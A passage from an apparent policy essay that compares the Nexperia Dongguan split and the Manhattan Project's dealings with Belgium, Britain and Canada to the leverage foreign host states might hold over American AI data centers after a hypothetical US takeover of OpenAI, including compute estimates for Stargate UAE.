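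Headquarters stopped direct wafer deliveries to Dongguan on October 26. In a letter to customers quoted by Malay Mail (2025), interim chief executive Stefan Tilger blamed the local managers for not paying on the agreed terms. The Chinese unit disputed this and said it had plenty of stock, according to Caixin's *Nexperia Halts Wafer Supply to Chinese Unit Amid Deepening Spat* (2025). Headquarters kept selling wafers directly to customers, who presumably had to arrange the packaging themselves.

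Nexperia's chips cost little, but carmakers can't finish a car without them. *Government intervention at Nexperia leads to concerns over chip shortages* (Hoefnagel, 2025) reported that by October 20 the European carmakers' trade association feared shortages. In a letter on November 19, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs confirmed that Nexperia's customers had run short of chips and that some had stopped production.

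Karremans had issued the order to protect the supply of chips, but a shortage followed within weeks. He argues that without the order, Nexperia's wafer production would soon have left Europe. Nobody can test that claim now, but the Enterprise Chamber gave it some support in February 2026, when it found indications that Zhang had restricted European managers' powers and changed the company's strategy without internal consultation. The court ordered an investigation, which Wingtech was still trying to stop in November.

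On November 1, 2025, the United States and China announced an arrangement that would let companies apply for exemptions from the export block. On November 19, after China had started approving exports, Karremans suspended his order. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) quotes him calling China's measures "a show of goodwill". Nexperia still had to tell him about any transfer of equipment or knowledge between its sites.

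In a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, a member of the pro-European party Volt accepted that the minister had needed to intervene. But the member compared him to a driver who had accelerated without updating the navigation, and asked whether he had foreseen China's reaction.

### Why headquarters could not run the plant

Headquarters owned all the shares in the main Chinese subsidiary, which normally lets a parent company replace the managers. But it could use that right only if people in Dongguan or Chinese officials acted on its decisions.

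In November 2025 Nexperia complained that its Chinese subsidiaries had misappropriated their corporate seals, opened unauthorized bank accounts and told customers to pay into them. A seal on a Chinese contract works much like an authorized signature, so whoever holds it can do business in the company's name. With the seals and the customers' money, the local managers could sign orders and pay wages without the head office in Nijmegen, and employees who sided with the head office would have been defying the people who paid them.

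Chinese law didn't help headquarters either. A Chinese company acts through its registered legal representative, and a shareholder who wants to replace that person has to register the change with the Chinese authorities. In 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia in Dongguan, seeking 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and the return of its control over the company. Before the case went to trial, a court there froze 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and its equipment business, along with Nexperia's stakes in its Chinese subsidiaries, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). Nexperia still owns the frozen shares, but it probably can't sell or transfer them.

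In the Rumasa case, English courts accepted Spain's authority over a subsidiary. Nexperia owns its Chinese plant through an equally direct chain, but it has not persuaded a Chinese court to put its managers back in charge.

Headquarters could put pressure on the Dongguan plant without relying on a court, because without wafers the plant would eventually have nothing to package. But the factories in Hamburg and Manchester also needed Dongguan, because the plants in Malaysia and the Philippines could not handle all their wafers. Headquarters estimated that the Chinese unit had enough stock for several months, while the export block left customers short within weeks. China could therefore wait longer than the Dutch government, which was facing requests for help from carmakers and their suppliers.

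### The plant as a bargaining chip

For those seven weeks, governments used the Dongguan plant mainly to put pressure on one another. China blocked exports, Washington and Beijing agreed on a way to resume them, and the Netherlands suspended its order once the chips were moving. Beijing could refuse export licenses, so it didn't have to seize the plant. All three governments imposed measures affecting Nexperia in 2025 and later retracted them, according to Business Reporter's *Dutch court orders Nexperia investigation, upholds decisions including Chinese CEO suspension*.

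The episode is good evidence that control of a plant can win a concession from another government, but the concession China won was modest. Zhang remained suspended and Wingtech did not get its votes back, because those decisions belonged to an independent court and Karremans could not bargain with them. Karremans also gave up fairly little by suspending the order. He cited the court's measures as one reason he could safely do so, and said that Nexperia no longer showed signs of the conduct that had prompted the order.

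The deal between governments didn't reunite the company either. It let finished chips cross the border, but it didn't settle who ran the Dongguan factory or make headquarters send wafers there. In its February 2026 ruling, the Enterprise Chamber still described a rift between the Chinese divisions and the rest of the company.

### The plant as a separate business

Both sides spent 2026 replacing what the other had withheld.

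| | Run from Nijmegen | Run from China |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | Own factories in Hamburg and Manchester | Chinese manufacturers |
| Packaging | Malaysia, the Philippines and outside contractors | Dongguan and Wuxi |
| Lost in the split | The plant behind about 70 percent of shipments | European wafers |
| Position in late 2026 | Still adding packaging capacity | Expects a fully Chinese supply chain for its three main product lines by the end of the year |

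The Chinese unit switched from 8-inch to 12-inch wafers, which it says hold 2.2 to 2.5 times as many chips. That is plausible, because a 12-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area and a smaller share of it is wasted at the edge. The unit and its suppliers began early production runs in July and August. The unit also cut the prices of some products, which it says it could afford because chips cost less to make on the larger wafers.

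The head of the Chinese unit gave this account of a recovery, and Wingtech's results don't yet support it. Revenue was 1.51 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026), and 2.1 billion in the first nine months, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. That leaves about 0.6 billion for the third quarter, down from an average of about 0.76 billion in the first two. The quarterly loss stayed at a little over 200 million. These figures cover all of Wingtech, and the new wafers had only just arrived, so the fourth quarter will be a better test.

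Headquarters now says that it has no control over the Chinese companies and that they play no part in its operations. In October 2026 it had still not received a substantive answer to its requests for basic financial information from them, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026). It has also sued Wingtech, the Chinese unit and Zhang for an estimated $2 billion in damages (Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026)).

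On November 11 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business or its search for investors, with fines totaling up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), Wingtech also says that the court-appointed officials proposed a "Two Circles" structure, in which Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies and outside investors would take control of the rest. The officials deny seeking to divide Nexperia but admit that the Chinese subsidiaries have in effect already separated from it.

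If the Chinese wafers prove good enough, headquarters will lose its main leverage over Dongguan. China will likewise gain less from blocking exports again as Nexperia expands its packaging in Malaysia and the Philippines. The plant was most useful in bargaining at the start, when neither side had a substitute.

### How far the comparison goes

China, the factory's host, was a rival power and the owner's home country. The managers in Dongguan could defy Nexperia's headquarters in Nijmegen while staying loyal to Wingtech, and they had their own government's support. If the US government took over OpenAI, most of the displaced owners would probably be American. Norway would have no Norwegian owner to defend. It might well object, but it would be less likely than China to encourage local managers to break away. The UAE is a harder case because Emirati state-backed investors own part of OpenAI.

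The Dutch also never took ownership of Nexperia. A US government that owned all of a lab's shares would have a clearer legal claim than a minister with a one-year veto and an administrator voting shares that belonged to someone else. But full ownership of Nexperia would not have given the Dutch back control of the seals or bank accounts in Dongguan. It might have made Wingtech and Beijing fight harder, because they would have had more to lose.

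Nexperia employed the people who ran its plant. Google is in a similar position at the data centers it owns in Finland. If the US government took over Alphabet, it would rely on local staff there to follow instructions. OpenAI is in a weaker position where it rents, as in Abu Dhabi, because the people who control access to the site work for another company and could lock OpenAI out without defying their employer.

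A packaging plant uses up wafers every day, whereas a cluster already has its chips and mainly uses up electricity, which the host controls. A cluster needs spare parts only when equipment fails, so cutting them off would probably hurt more slowly than the wafer halt did. An American company could have a faster effect by cutting off remote access or revoking software licenses, if the operator relied on them. The host would also have more trouble finding substitutes than Nexperia's Chinese unit, which brought in new wafers for simple chips in less than a year, because very few companies can make advanced AI chips.

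The Dongguan factory's customers depended on physical goods that Chinese officials could stop at the border. An AI data center sends its results over a network, so if the host country shut it down, many customers could move to another one with spare capacity. Nexperia's customers had more trouble finding another source of chips, which gave China much of its leverage.

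## The Manhattan Project's partners: Congo uranium, the Montreal laboratory and the British bomb

Like Nexperia, the Manhattan Project relied on foreign sites for things it could not easily replace. About two-thirds of its uranium came from the Belgian Congo, and much of the early physics came from Britain. The United States kept buying the Congo's ore for more than a decade while putting off most of what it had promised Belgium in return. In 1946 it stopped sharing most of its research with Britain, which tested its own bomb in 1952.

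### Uranium from the Belgian Congo

By the end of 1946 the project had acquired about 10,000 short tons of uranium oxide. The Congo supplied 68 percent of it, the Colorado Plateau 13 percent and Canada 11 percent, according to Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program*.

At first Belgium had little to bargain with. Germany occupied the country, and the Congo's uranium belonged to Union Minière du Haut Katanga, a Belgian mining company that had found few buyers for it before the war. In 1940 the company's director, Edgar Sengier, shipped more than 1,000 tons of rich ore to a warehouse in New York. By April 1942 the company was pressing the Americans to take 3,000 tons and hinting at thousands more, according to historian Brian Villa's *Alliance Politics and Atomic Collaboration, 1941-1943*.

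Belgium's position improved once Washington and London began to think about postwar control of uranium. In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill created the Combined Development Trust, a joint purchasing agency. Its main job was to secure uranium and thorium outside American and British territory, according to an editors' note on a memorandum by David Lilienthal, who later chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission.

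Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, also chaired the Combined Development Trust. Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, estimated that the trust's group of countries controlled 97 percent of uranium output from the producing countries. He thought that total control was impossible and that the Soviet Union could use its own low-grade deposits only if it disregarded the cost. The Soviet Union largely did so, also mined in Eastern Europe, and tested a bomb in 1949.

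The trust needed the Belgian government's help to secure the Congo's ore for the long term. Paul-Henri Spaak (1944) set out the terms on September 26, 1944, in *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs (Spaak) to the American Ambassador*. Belgium guaranteed delivery of ore containing about 1,720 short tons of uranium oxide. It also gave the two governments first refusal on all the Congo's uranium and thorium until ten years after the contract was complete. Belgium could keep some ore for research and industry, but it needed American and British agreement to use any for energy.

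In return, the buyers would help the company get the materials it needed to reopen the mine. Under paragraph 9(a), they would also let Belgium take part on "equitable terms" if they ever used the ore to produce commercial energy. Belgium's obligations were specific and started at once, but paragraph 9(a) set no date or amount, and only the buyers could decide when commercial use began.

### What Belgium asked for and received

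In May 1947 Spaak, by then also prime minister, asked Washington and London how they would carry out paragraph 9(a). The American ambassador, Alan Kirk, forwarded Spaak's memorandum, which called the paragraph "of paramount importance for Belgium" (Kirk 1947, *The Ambassador in Belgium (Kirk) to the Secretary of State*).

Congress had meanwhile passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after the senator who sponsored it. It barred sharing information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any other country until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Most members of Congress had never heard of the secret Belgian agreement. *Memorandum of Conversation* (Edmund Gullion, 1947) records that Spaak told the ambassador it was unfortunate that the act conflicted with the "treaty".

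At the meeting Gullion describes, American officials suggested sending Belgium some radioactive isotopes to improve public relations. Lilienthal explained that the equipment for industrial atomic energy was in many respects the same as that for making bombs. Helping Belgium build a plant would therefore depend on whether Washington wanted such plants in Europe. He advised the ambassador to keep this in mind but not to discuss it with Spaak.

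Belgium kept delivering uranium. Soviet officials also asked for some during trade talks in 1948, but Spaak dismissed the request as a political maneuver, according to Millard (1948), an American diplomat. Belgium relied on the United States for its security, so selling to Moscow was never a serious option.

Pressure from the Belgian parliament revived the negotiations. In a letter reproduced by the U.S. State Department (1951), the foreign minister warned that he could not keep the country in uncertainty indefinitely. Belgium now wanted a higher export tax and wanted the buyers to help pay for the Congo's social programs and defense. The Congo had lost revenue because the negotiators left the tax open in 1944. They did so to conceal how important uranium was, according to a Belgian memorandum in the files of the U.S. State Department.

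Washington and London refused to pay for the Congo's social programs or defense. The U.S. State Department's *Statement of the Position of the United States and the United Kingdom* argued that uranium had no significant commercial use and that American bombs already protected Belgium. The two governments had raised the uranium price from $1.45 a pound in 1945 to $3.40 and would soon pay $3.90. American consumer prices rose by less than half between 1945 and 1951. The governments expected to pay $68 to $78 million for 20 million pounds of uranium over four years, of which $18 million would go to the Congo in export taxes.

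They offered another $8 million, or 40 cents a pound, for a Belgian atomic research program. This was a concession, but a small one given that Belgium had supplied most of the uranium for the American arsenal.

The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of Anglo-American-Belgian Representatives at the Department of State* (1951) show the two sides arguing about a fair price. Pierre Ryckmans, a former governor-general of the Congo, wanted the tax to reflect the ore's intrinsic value. The British replied that the ore had no commercial value. Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal, preferred not to agree to any tax. He thought Congress would pay more readily if Belgium had already imposed one and left the United States no choice. The Atomic Energy Commission later approved a draft settlement with more revenue for the Congo and technical help for Belgium. No Congolese representative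 attended the June meeting, although Ryckmans worried that a deal without money for the Congo would look like colonialism.

Belgium had to wait for most of the technology until 1955, when it signed agreements with the United States and Britain after Congress had loosened the McMahon Act. The British agreement, published in the UK Foreign Office's *Co-operation in the Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy* (1955), let Belgium get the information it needed to build power reactors and let it buy enriched uranium to run them. Security-cleared Belgians could also help build the reactors at Calder Hall, Britain's first nuclear power station. The buyers' first option on the Congo's output fell to 90 percent for 1956 and 1957, and to 75 percent for the next three years.

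Belgium eventually got a reasonable deal, but it took eleven years, even though the Americans needed its ore every year. A host state that supplied only land and electricity for American chips would have less bargaining power. Without amounts and dates, the shares of AI's benefits that Aschenbrenner and Harris and Harris would offer partners would be about as hard to enforce as paragraph 9(a). A host that had studied the Belgian case would ask for something it could use immediately, such as reserved compute or a working copy of each model.

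### How Britain turned down a joint project

In 1940 two physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium-235 rather than tons. *Crucial Helpful Practically Nil*, a scholarly article on Britain's wartime contribution, points out that this calculation made the weapon look possible and gave Britain more influence in discussions with the Americans. In July 1941 a British government committee reported that a bomb could decide wars and that no nation could risk being without one.

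Roosevelt offered Britain a joint project that autumn, with the United States paying for research and development. He and Vannevar Bush, his main scientific adviser on the bomb, thought Canada would be the best place to do the work. The British government replied slowly and condescendingly. Margaret Gowing, the official British historian, concluded that the main reason was reluctance to share such a powerful weapon, as Villa notes.

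The Americans decided to go ahead alone, and their project soon overtook Britain's. When Britain proposed closer cooperation in August 1942, the Americans had little reason to agree. By early 1943 they would share information only where Britain could help with the wartime work and use the information at once. James Conant, Bush's colleague, doubted that Britain would have been more generous in America's position.

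### Montreal and the heavy water plant at Trail

British officials had by then decided to move a team of British and French reactor scientists from Cambridge to Montreal. The team planned to build a reactor that used heavy water, which slows neutrons so that ordinary uranium can sustain a chain reaction. The first scientists arrived at the end of 1942, just as the Americans were cutting off information. The Montreal laboratory later grew to more than 300 staff, about half of them Canadians.

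The Montreal laboratory's heavy water was supposed to come from Trail, British Columbia, where a Canadian company was installing American equipment at its own plant. The United States paid about $2.8 million for the equipment and had a contract for the output. No heavy water reached Montreal during the dispute, and by June 1943 the laboratory's work had stopped.

Trail is the closest parallel in this history to an American-financed data center in a partner country. The British representative urged Canada to seize the plant. C. D. Howe, the Canadian minister responsible for the atomic program, apparently explored the idea and went no further. The documents don't record why, but Villa thinks the reason is clearly that Canada could not have forced the Americans to hand over the patents, specifications and procedures. Construction had also barely begun. A host country that seized a finished cluster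 would at least have working chips, though like G42 it would still depend on American suppliers.

Canada had more success by asking for the plant's entire first year of output. When its chief scientific official made the request, Bush persuaded a shocked American committee to accept the idea and did not ask for compensation. He wanted Canada involved in controlling atomic energy after the war and expected it to side with the United States against Britain.

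Howe also overestimated Canada's position. In January 1944 he told the cabinet's war committee that Canada was the world's main source of uranium. Before December 1943 Canada had produced only 690 tons of ore, while the Congo had produced 6,500 and Colorado 2,000. Villa calculates that even the most wasteful American plan would have needed 4,404 tons by February 1945, by which time the Congo and Colorado would have supplied 4,518. A complete Canadian embargo would have affected only 10 to 15 percent of American supplies. Villa also points out that the Canadian mining company was eager to sell, whereas Gowing had thought the American contracts for Canadian ore left Britain with no other source. The Canadian government expropriated the company's shares in 1944, after failing to buy them quietly.

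According to the U.S. State Department, Groves warned the joint American, British and Canadian committee in December 1945 of a worldwide trend toward nationalizing uranium.

A host state could misjudge its own importance in much the same way. The first phase of Stargate UAE is very large by Emirati standards but would add very little to American compute.

### The terms of the Quebec Agreement

Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in Quebec on August 19, 1943, to restore cooperation. As part of a larger bargain, Churchill also accepted the American timetable for invading Normandy. The terms in the table come from Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943).

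| Subject | What the two leaders agreed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Use | They would never use the bomb against each other, and would use it against others only with each other's consent | Britain consented to its use against Japan in July 1945 and gave up its veto in January 1948 |
| Secrecy | Neither would tell third parties anything without the other's consent | The French scientists in Montreal became a source of friction and had all left by January 1946 |
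| Commercial rights | The US president would decide Britain's share of postwar industrial benefits | The clause lapsed in January 1948 |
| Joint committee | Three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would agree on the program and allocate scarce materials | The committee outlived the agreement and divided the Congo's ore |
| Scientific research | People working on the same part of the project would exchange information fully | The McMahon Act ended most exchanges |
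| Large plants | Exchanges would need special arrangements approved by the committee | In April 1946 Truman refused to help Britain build a plant |

The limits on sharing protected the most valuable knowledge, how to produce bomb material on an industrial scale, but only imperfectly. The Americans would not tell the Montreal team about plutonium chemistry, but they supplied irradiated uranium from which the team could work it out. They also lent 19 tons of heavy water and 5 tons of uranium metal for a reactor in Ontario. A smaller reactor there, the first outside the United States, started up in September 1945.

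Britain also sent about two dozen scientists to Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the bomb. One of them, William Penney, later led Britain's own bomb program.

### The break after the war

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full military and commercial collaboration after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement" (Atomic Archive, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, 1944). "Tube Alloys" was the British code name for the bomb project. The agreement was not a treaty, and the Senate never voted on it. Roosevelt died seven months later. When the British brought up the agreement, American officials couldn't find his copy, and London had to send them a photocopy.

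In November 1945 Truman, the British prime minister Clement Attlee and the Canadian prime minister Mackenzie King again promised "full and effective cooperation". The Americans soon made clear that they meant only basic research. Trust suffered further in February 1946, when the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. One of the spies, the British physicist Alan Nunn May, had worked at the Montreal laboratory.

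The McMahon Act, which ended the partnership, became law that August. Few members of Congress knew about the Quebec Agreement when they voted on the act. In 1947 some senior senators learned that Britain had a veto over the use of American bombs, and they were furious.

Britain still had a claim to the Congo's ore through the joint purchasing trust. The U.S. State Department recorded that after Japan's surrender, British members asked the joint committee to allocate new supplies according to the three governments' needs. The United States wanted the ore for its growing arsenal, so Britain could bargain with its claim after the United States stopped sharing its bomb research. In January 1948 Britain gave up its veto over the bomb and let the United States have all the Congo's ore for two years in return for limited technical information.

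A small group of ministers around Attlee had secretly decided in January 1947 to build a British bomb. Penney's team tested it off northwestern Australia in October 1952. Four weeks later the United States tested a far more powerful thermonuclear device. Britain tested its own hydrogen bombs in 1957, the year the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Congress amended the act in 1958, and the two countries signed the agreement under which they still cooperate on nuclear weapons.

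### How much exclusion mattered

British leaders wanted their own bomb well before Congress passed the McMahon Act. They had turned down a joint project in 1941 largely to keep control of the weapon. By the summer of 1943, Villa writes, a British bomb after the war was an absolute priority for Churchill. In December 1945, eight months before the act, Attlee's ministers approved a reactor to make plutonium. The Americans would have accepted a plutonium plant in Canada, but Britain did not want to depend even on Canada for bomb material.

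There is also evidence that American treatment of Britain mattered. In October 1946 Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, overrode colleagues worried about the cost of a uranium enrichment plant. He said he didn't want any successor to be spoken to the way the US secretary of state had just spoken to him.

Better access might also have changed British plans. In December 1949 American, British and Canadian negotiators drafted a deal in which Britain and Canada would give up producing bombs in exchange for American research secrets. Papers Past's *Partnership In Atomic Weapons*, a newspaper report from the time, cites diplomatic sources and adds that the deal would have removed a threat to American supplies of foreign uranium. In February 1950 Britain arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos, and the talks collapsed. Britain might not have kept its side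 of such a deal, but its government was willing to discuss one three years into its own program.

The McMahon Act also applied to Canada, which by 1947 had trained scientists, uranium and one of the world's most powerful research reactors, capable of producing plutonium. The Canadian government didn't want a bomb, so it never built one. This suggests that Britain built a bomb because it already wanted one, and that exclusion probably made its program slower, more expensive and harder to abandon.

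France was never part of the wartime partnership, but several of the French scientists from Montreal joined its new atomic energy commission. Bertrand Goldschmidt, who had worked on plutonium extraction in Canada, led the same work in France. France tested a bomb in 1960. Sending the scientists home had protected the partnership's secrets for a while, but it had also given France people who knew much of the chemistry.

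### Trained scientists and leased chips

Aschenbrenner offers the Quebec Agreement as a model for an AI coalition but doesn't address its collapse. Two leaders made the agreement's promises in secret. After one of them died, Congress, which knew almost nothing about the promises, passed a law that made most of them impossible to keep. An AI coalition that relied on a president's word could fail in the same way, and its partners would have good reason to prepare for that.

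Whether host countries could respond as Britain did would depend mainly on their people. Britain left the Manhattan Project with scientists who had worked on most of the main problems and could reconstruct much of what they had seen. Hosting a data center doesn't give a country this kind of expertise. Technicians at Narvik will learn to run power, cooling and networks, while the people who design and train OpenAI's models work elsewhere. If Washington cut Norway off, the country would still have the chips if their owner stayed, but it would have few people who had trained a frontier model.

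The UAE would be better placed because it already has institutes that train their own models, although those models are well behind OpenAI's. Britain would probably be best placed of the three because Google DeepMind began there and still employs many researchers in London. Britain currently hosts none of OpenAI's Stargate capacity, so the number of chips in a country is a poor guide to which partner could start a rival project.

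Model weights complicate the comparison because a copied model is ready to run, whereas a British scientist in 1946 could take home knowledge of how to build a bomb but not a working one. A country that hosts data centers but has few researchers could therefore threaten an American monopoly more than Canada's heavy water plant ever did, at least until the copied model became obsolete.

Obsolescence is a much bigger problem in AI than it was for Britain's bomb. Britain tested its first bomb nearly six years after deciding to build one, just as the Americans were moving on to hydrogen bombs. The older design could still destroy a city, so it remained a useful deterrent. A country that took six years to match today's best AI model would have a model with much less military or commercial value. To bargain its way back into an American project, as Britain did in 1958, it would have to stay much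 closer to the frontier.

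## What a host state could do with a cluster after a takeover

Even a host state with few frontier researchers would have several uses for a cluster after a US takeover of OpenAI. It could keep serving the new owner on better terms, withhold the capacity, rent it to someone else, or train a national model. The table shows who would supply what at Stargate UAE if G42 owns the chips. (An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download the weights.)

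| What the site needs | Serve the new owner | Withhold capacity | Rent to someone else | Train a national model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | State utility | None | State utility | State utility |
| Operators | OpenAI and Oracle | Guards at the door | G42 or the new tenant | G42 |
| Software updates | Nvidia and OpenAI | None | Nvidia and the new tenant | Nvidia |
| Spare parts | Nvidia and other American suppliers | None | The same suppliers, if they agree | The same suppliers, if they agree |
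| Weights | OpenAI | None | The new tenant | An open-weight model or a new one |
| Researchers | OpenAI's | None | The new tenant's | The UAE's own or foreign hires |

The host controls the electricity supply in every case, and supply wouldn't limit any of these choices at first. The first 200 megawatts would equal only about 1 percent of the UAE's current demand, based on the estimate for the full campus in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

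Spare parts would run out slowly. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty chips or chip memory interrupted the run 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, about 9 percent of the chips would cause an interruption in a year, and some of those chips would need only a restart. A host without new parts could probably keep most of a cluster running for a year or two by stripping broken machines, but a fault in the cooling or the network could stop many chips at once.

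### Serving the new owner on better terms

Keeping OpenAI as the tenant fits the UAE's stated goals. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, hopes the country will export AI services, and the government plans to use AI agents in half of its sectors, services and operations by 2028, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). Both depend on good models, and the UAE gets many of its best ones from OpenAI.

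The UAE could still demand concessions in return for its cooperation. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list what a government can demand from companies with data centers on its soil, including taxes, local partners, rules on where data stays and help with training local staff. G42 could also raise the rent. If rent for the first phase is $1.5 billion to $5 billion a year, as estimated earlier, a 10 percent increase would bring in another $150 million to $500 million a year.

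A share of the machines might be worth more to the UAE than the money. A tenth of the first phase would be about 25,000 H100-equivalents. The French lab Mistral trained Mistral Large 3 in 2025 on 3,000 H200s, which do arithmetic at about the same speed as H100s. The US would lose little by giving up a tenth of the site, so this looks like an easy concession.

Access to new models would be a harder one, as it would be for Britain, because only OpenAI's new owner could supply the updates.

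### Withholding capacity

A host needs no technical skill to shut a cluster down. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think a country or bloc with a meaningful share of the world's compute could gain something like the power OPEC's members have over oil. They think even a single-digit share would probably be enough to impose real costs, "if it can credibly be taken offline".

Stargate UAE does not yet have 1 percent of the world's compute. Its first phase would equal 1.3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. If that stock only doubled in 2026, the first phase would open with about 0.6 percent. The full gigawatt would have 1 percent in early 2028 if the world's stock tripled in each of the two years before, or 3 percent if it doubled in each.

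Larger shares are mostly still planned. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, thinks the six Gulf monarchies together could take 5 to 10 percent of new AI chips over the next decade. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, aims to have 6.6 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2034. *Nvidia in the Gulf* (Powers 2026), an essay critical of the region's alliance with Silicon Valley, puts this at 6 to 7 percent of the world's AI workload. That is probably too high, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a forecast that worldwide capacity will already exceed 100 gigawatts by 2030.

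The effect on the tenant matters more than the share of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI had committed to roughly triple its spending on compute in 2026. If its compute also tripled, the first phase would be just under 5 percent of OpenAI's total compute, and losing it would set OpenAI back a little over two weeks of compute growth.

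The comparison with oil also overstates the host's leverage. An oil producer that stops pumping can sell the same oil later, but unused computing time is lost. G42 would lose roughly $125 million to $400 million in rent a month. If OpenAI's services for Emirati ministries and the state oil company ran on the site, shutting it down would cut those off too.

Carnegie's claim is stronger for a group of hosts. If every country outside the United States and China withheld its compute at once, American companies would lose closer to the 10 to 20 percent share estimated earlier. Chips are already scarce, so prices would rise quickly. But hosts such as Norway and the UAE would have to agree on what they wanted, and many of the machines belong to American companies that would resist. A single host could cause trouble for customers who need a data center nearby, but it could do little to disrupt training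 runs in the United States.

### Renting to someone else

A host that rented the cluster to a new tenant would mainly need to keep the site working, because the tenant would bring its own model weights and researchers. Demand is strong enough that SpaceX now rents machines to Google as well as Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. American labs are also willing to work in the Gulf. Powers writes that OpenAI's most advanced open-weight models already run in Saudi data centers and that xAI will soon train its own models in the country.

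The value of this option depends on how many labs Washington takes over. If it took over only OpenAI, another American company could rent the cluster instead. If it took over all the frontier labs, the remaining customers would be cloud companies, smaller developers such as Mistral, and other governments. They could probably fill 200 megawatts, but might pay less rent.

A host state would give up more by turning to a Chinese tenant or supplier. G42 removed Huawei's chips from its data centers and sold its Chinese technology holdings to get American chips, though Powers notes that its stake in ByteDance went to another Emirati state vehicle. Switching back would be difficult because China can't yet supply enough chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarizes a November 2026 estimate that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's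 Colossus 2. The Middle East Institute says that only the United States can support gigawatt-scale sites in the Gulf for now, but it thinks Beijing may close the gap in a few years. The US Commerce Department, which in November 2025 cleared G42 to buy chips for Stargate UAE, could also refuse to license replacement chips.

### A training run on 200 megawatts

A simple calculation shows how large a model the UAE could train if it kept the machines for itself. Epoch AI projects about 2.02 million H100-equivalents for the full gigawatt, so a proportional fifth of that would be 404,000. Each can do at most 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Suppose the chips do 40 percent of the work they could do in theory, and the run lasts 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

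404,000 × (1.98 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations

This is too high for the first phase, whose 253,000 H100-equivalents lower the result to 1.6 × 10²⁷.

Chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but many developers still train in 16-bit for accuracy. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) studied the models of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found only one trained in 8-bit. They also assumed that the companies' chips ran at just 15 to 35 percent of their theoretical maximum speed during the main stage of training.

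The largest known training run is still that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

| Assumptions for a 90-day run | H100-equivalents | Operations | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gigawatt, 8-bit, 40% utilization | 2.02 million | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 25 times |
| Proportional fifth, 8-bit, 40% | 404,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 5 times |
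| First phase, 8-bit, 40% | 253,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 3 times |
| First phase, 16-bit, 40% | 253,000 | 7.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 times |
| First phase, 16-bit, 15% | 253,000 | 2.9 × 10²⁶ | 0.6 times |

The figure for the full gigawatt agrees with *AI Sovereignty* (2026), which gives 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ operations for sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts frontier training runs in 2026 at about 3 × 10²⁶, so in theory the first phase could match or exceed any run whose size has been publicly estimated.

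The unpublished runs are probably larger. Leading labs now rarely disclose their training compute. Epoch AI finds that frontier runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth had continued after Grok 4, the largest runs would now be near 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or three times what the first phase could do in 90 days. Anthropic's cluster in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents and could do nearly three times as much as the first phase in the same time.

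The UAE could extend its training run beyond 90 days, but chips and training methods keep improving, so a rival that starts later with better ones can finish with a better model. Epoch AI uses this tradeoff to estimate how long a training run can usefully last.

### What the chips don't provide

Before a lab starts its final training run, it has to find out what works. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took 9.6 percent of compute spending on research and development at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. Most of the rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released.

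If the UAE did all the work on the first phase and divided its chip time as MiniMax did, the 90-day run would become a project of about 13 months. If it divided the time as OpenAI did, the project would take more than two and a half years. By then, frontier runs might be more than 50 times larger if they kept growing fivefold a year.

Grok 4 shows the danger of skipping the experiments. It had more training data than any earlier model, but reviewers didn't find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Some suspect xAI lacked its rivals' better training methods. A country with fewer experienced researchers than xAI could easily do worse.

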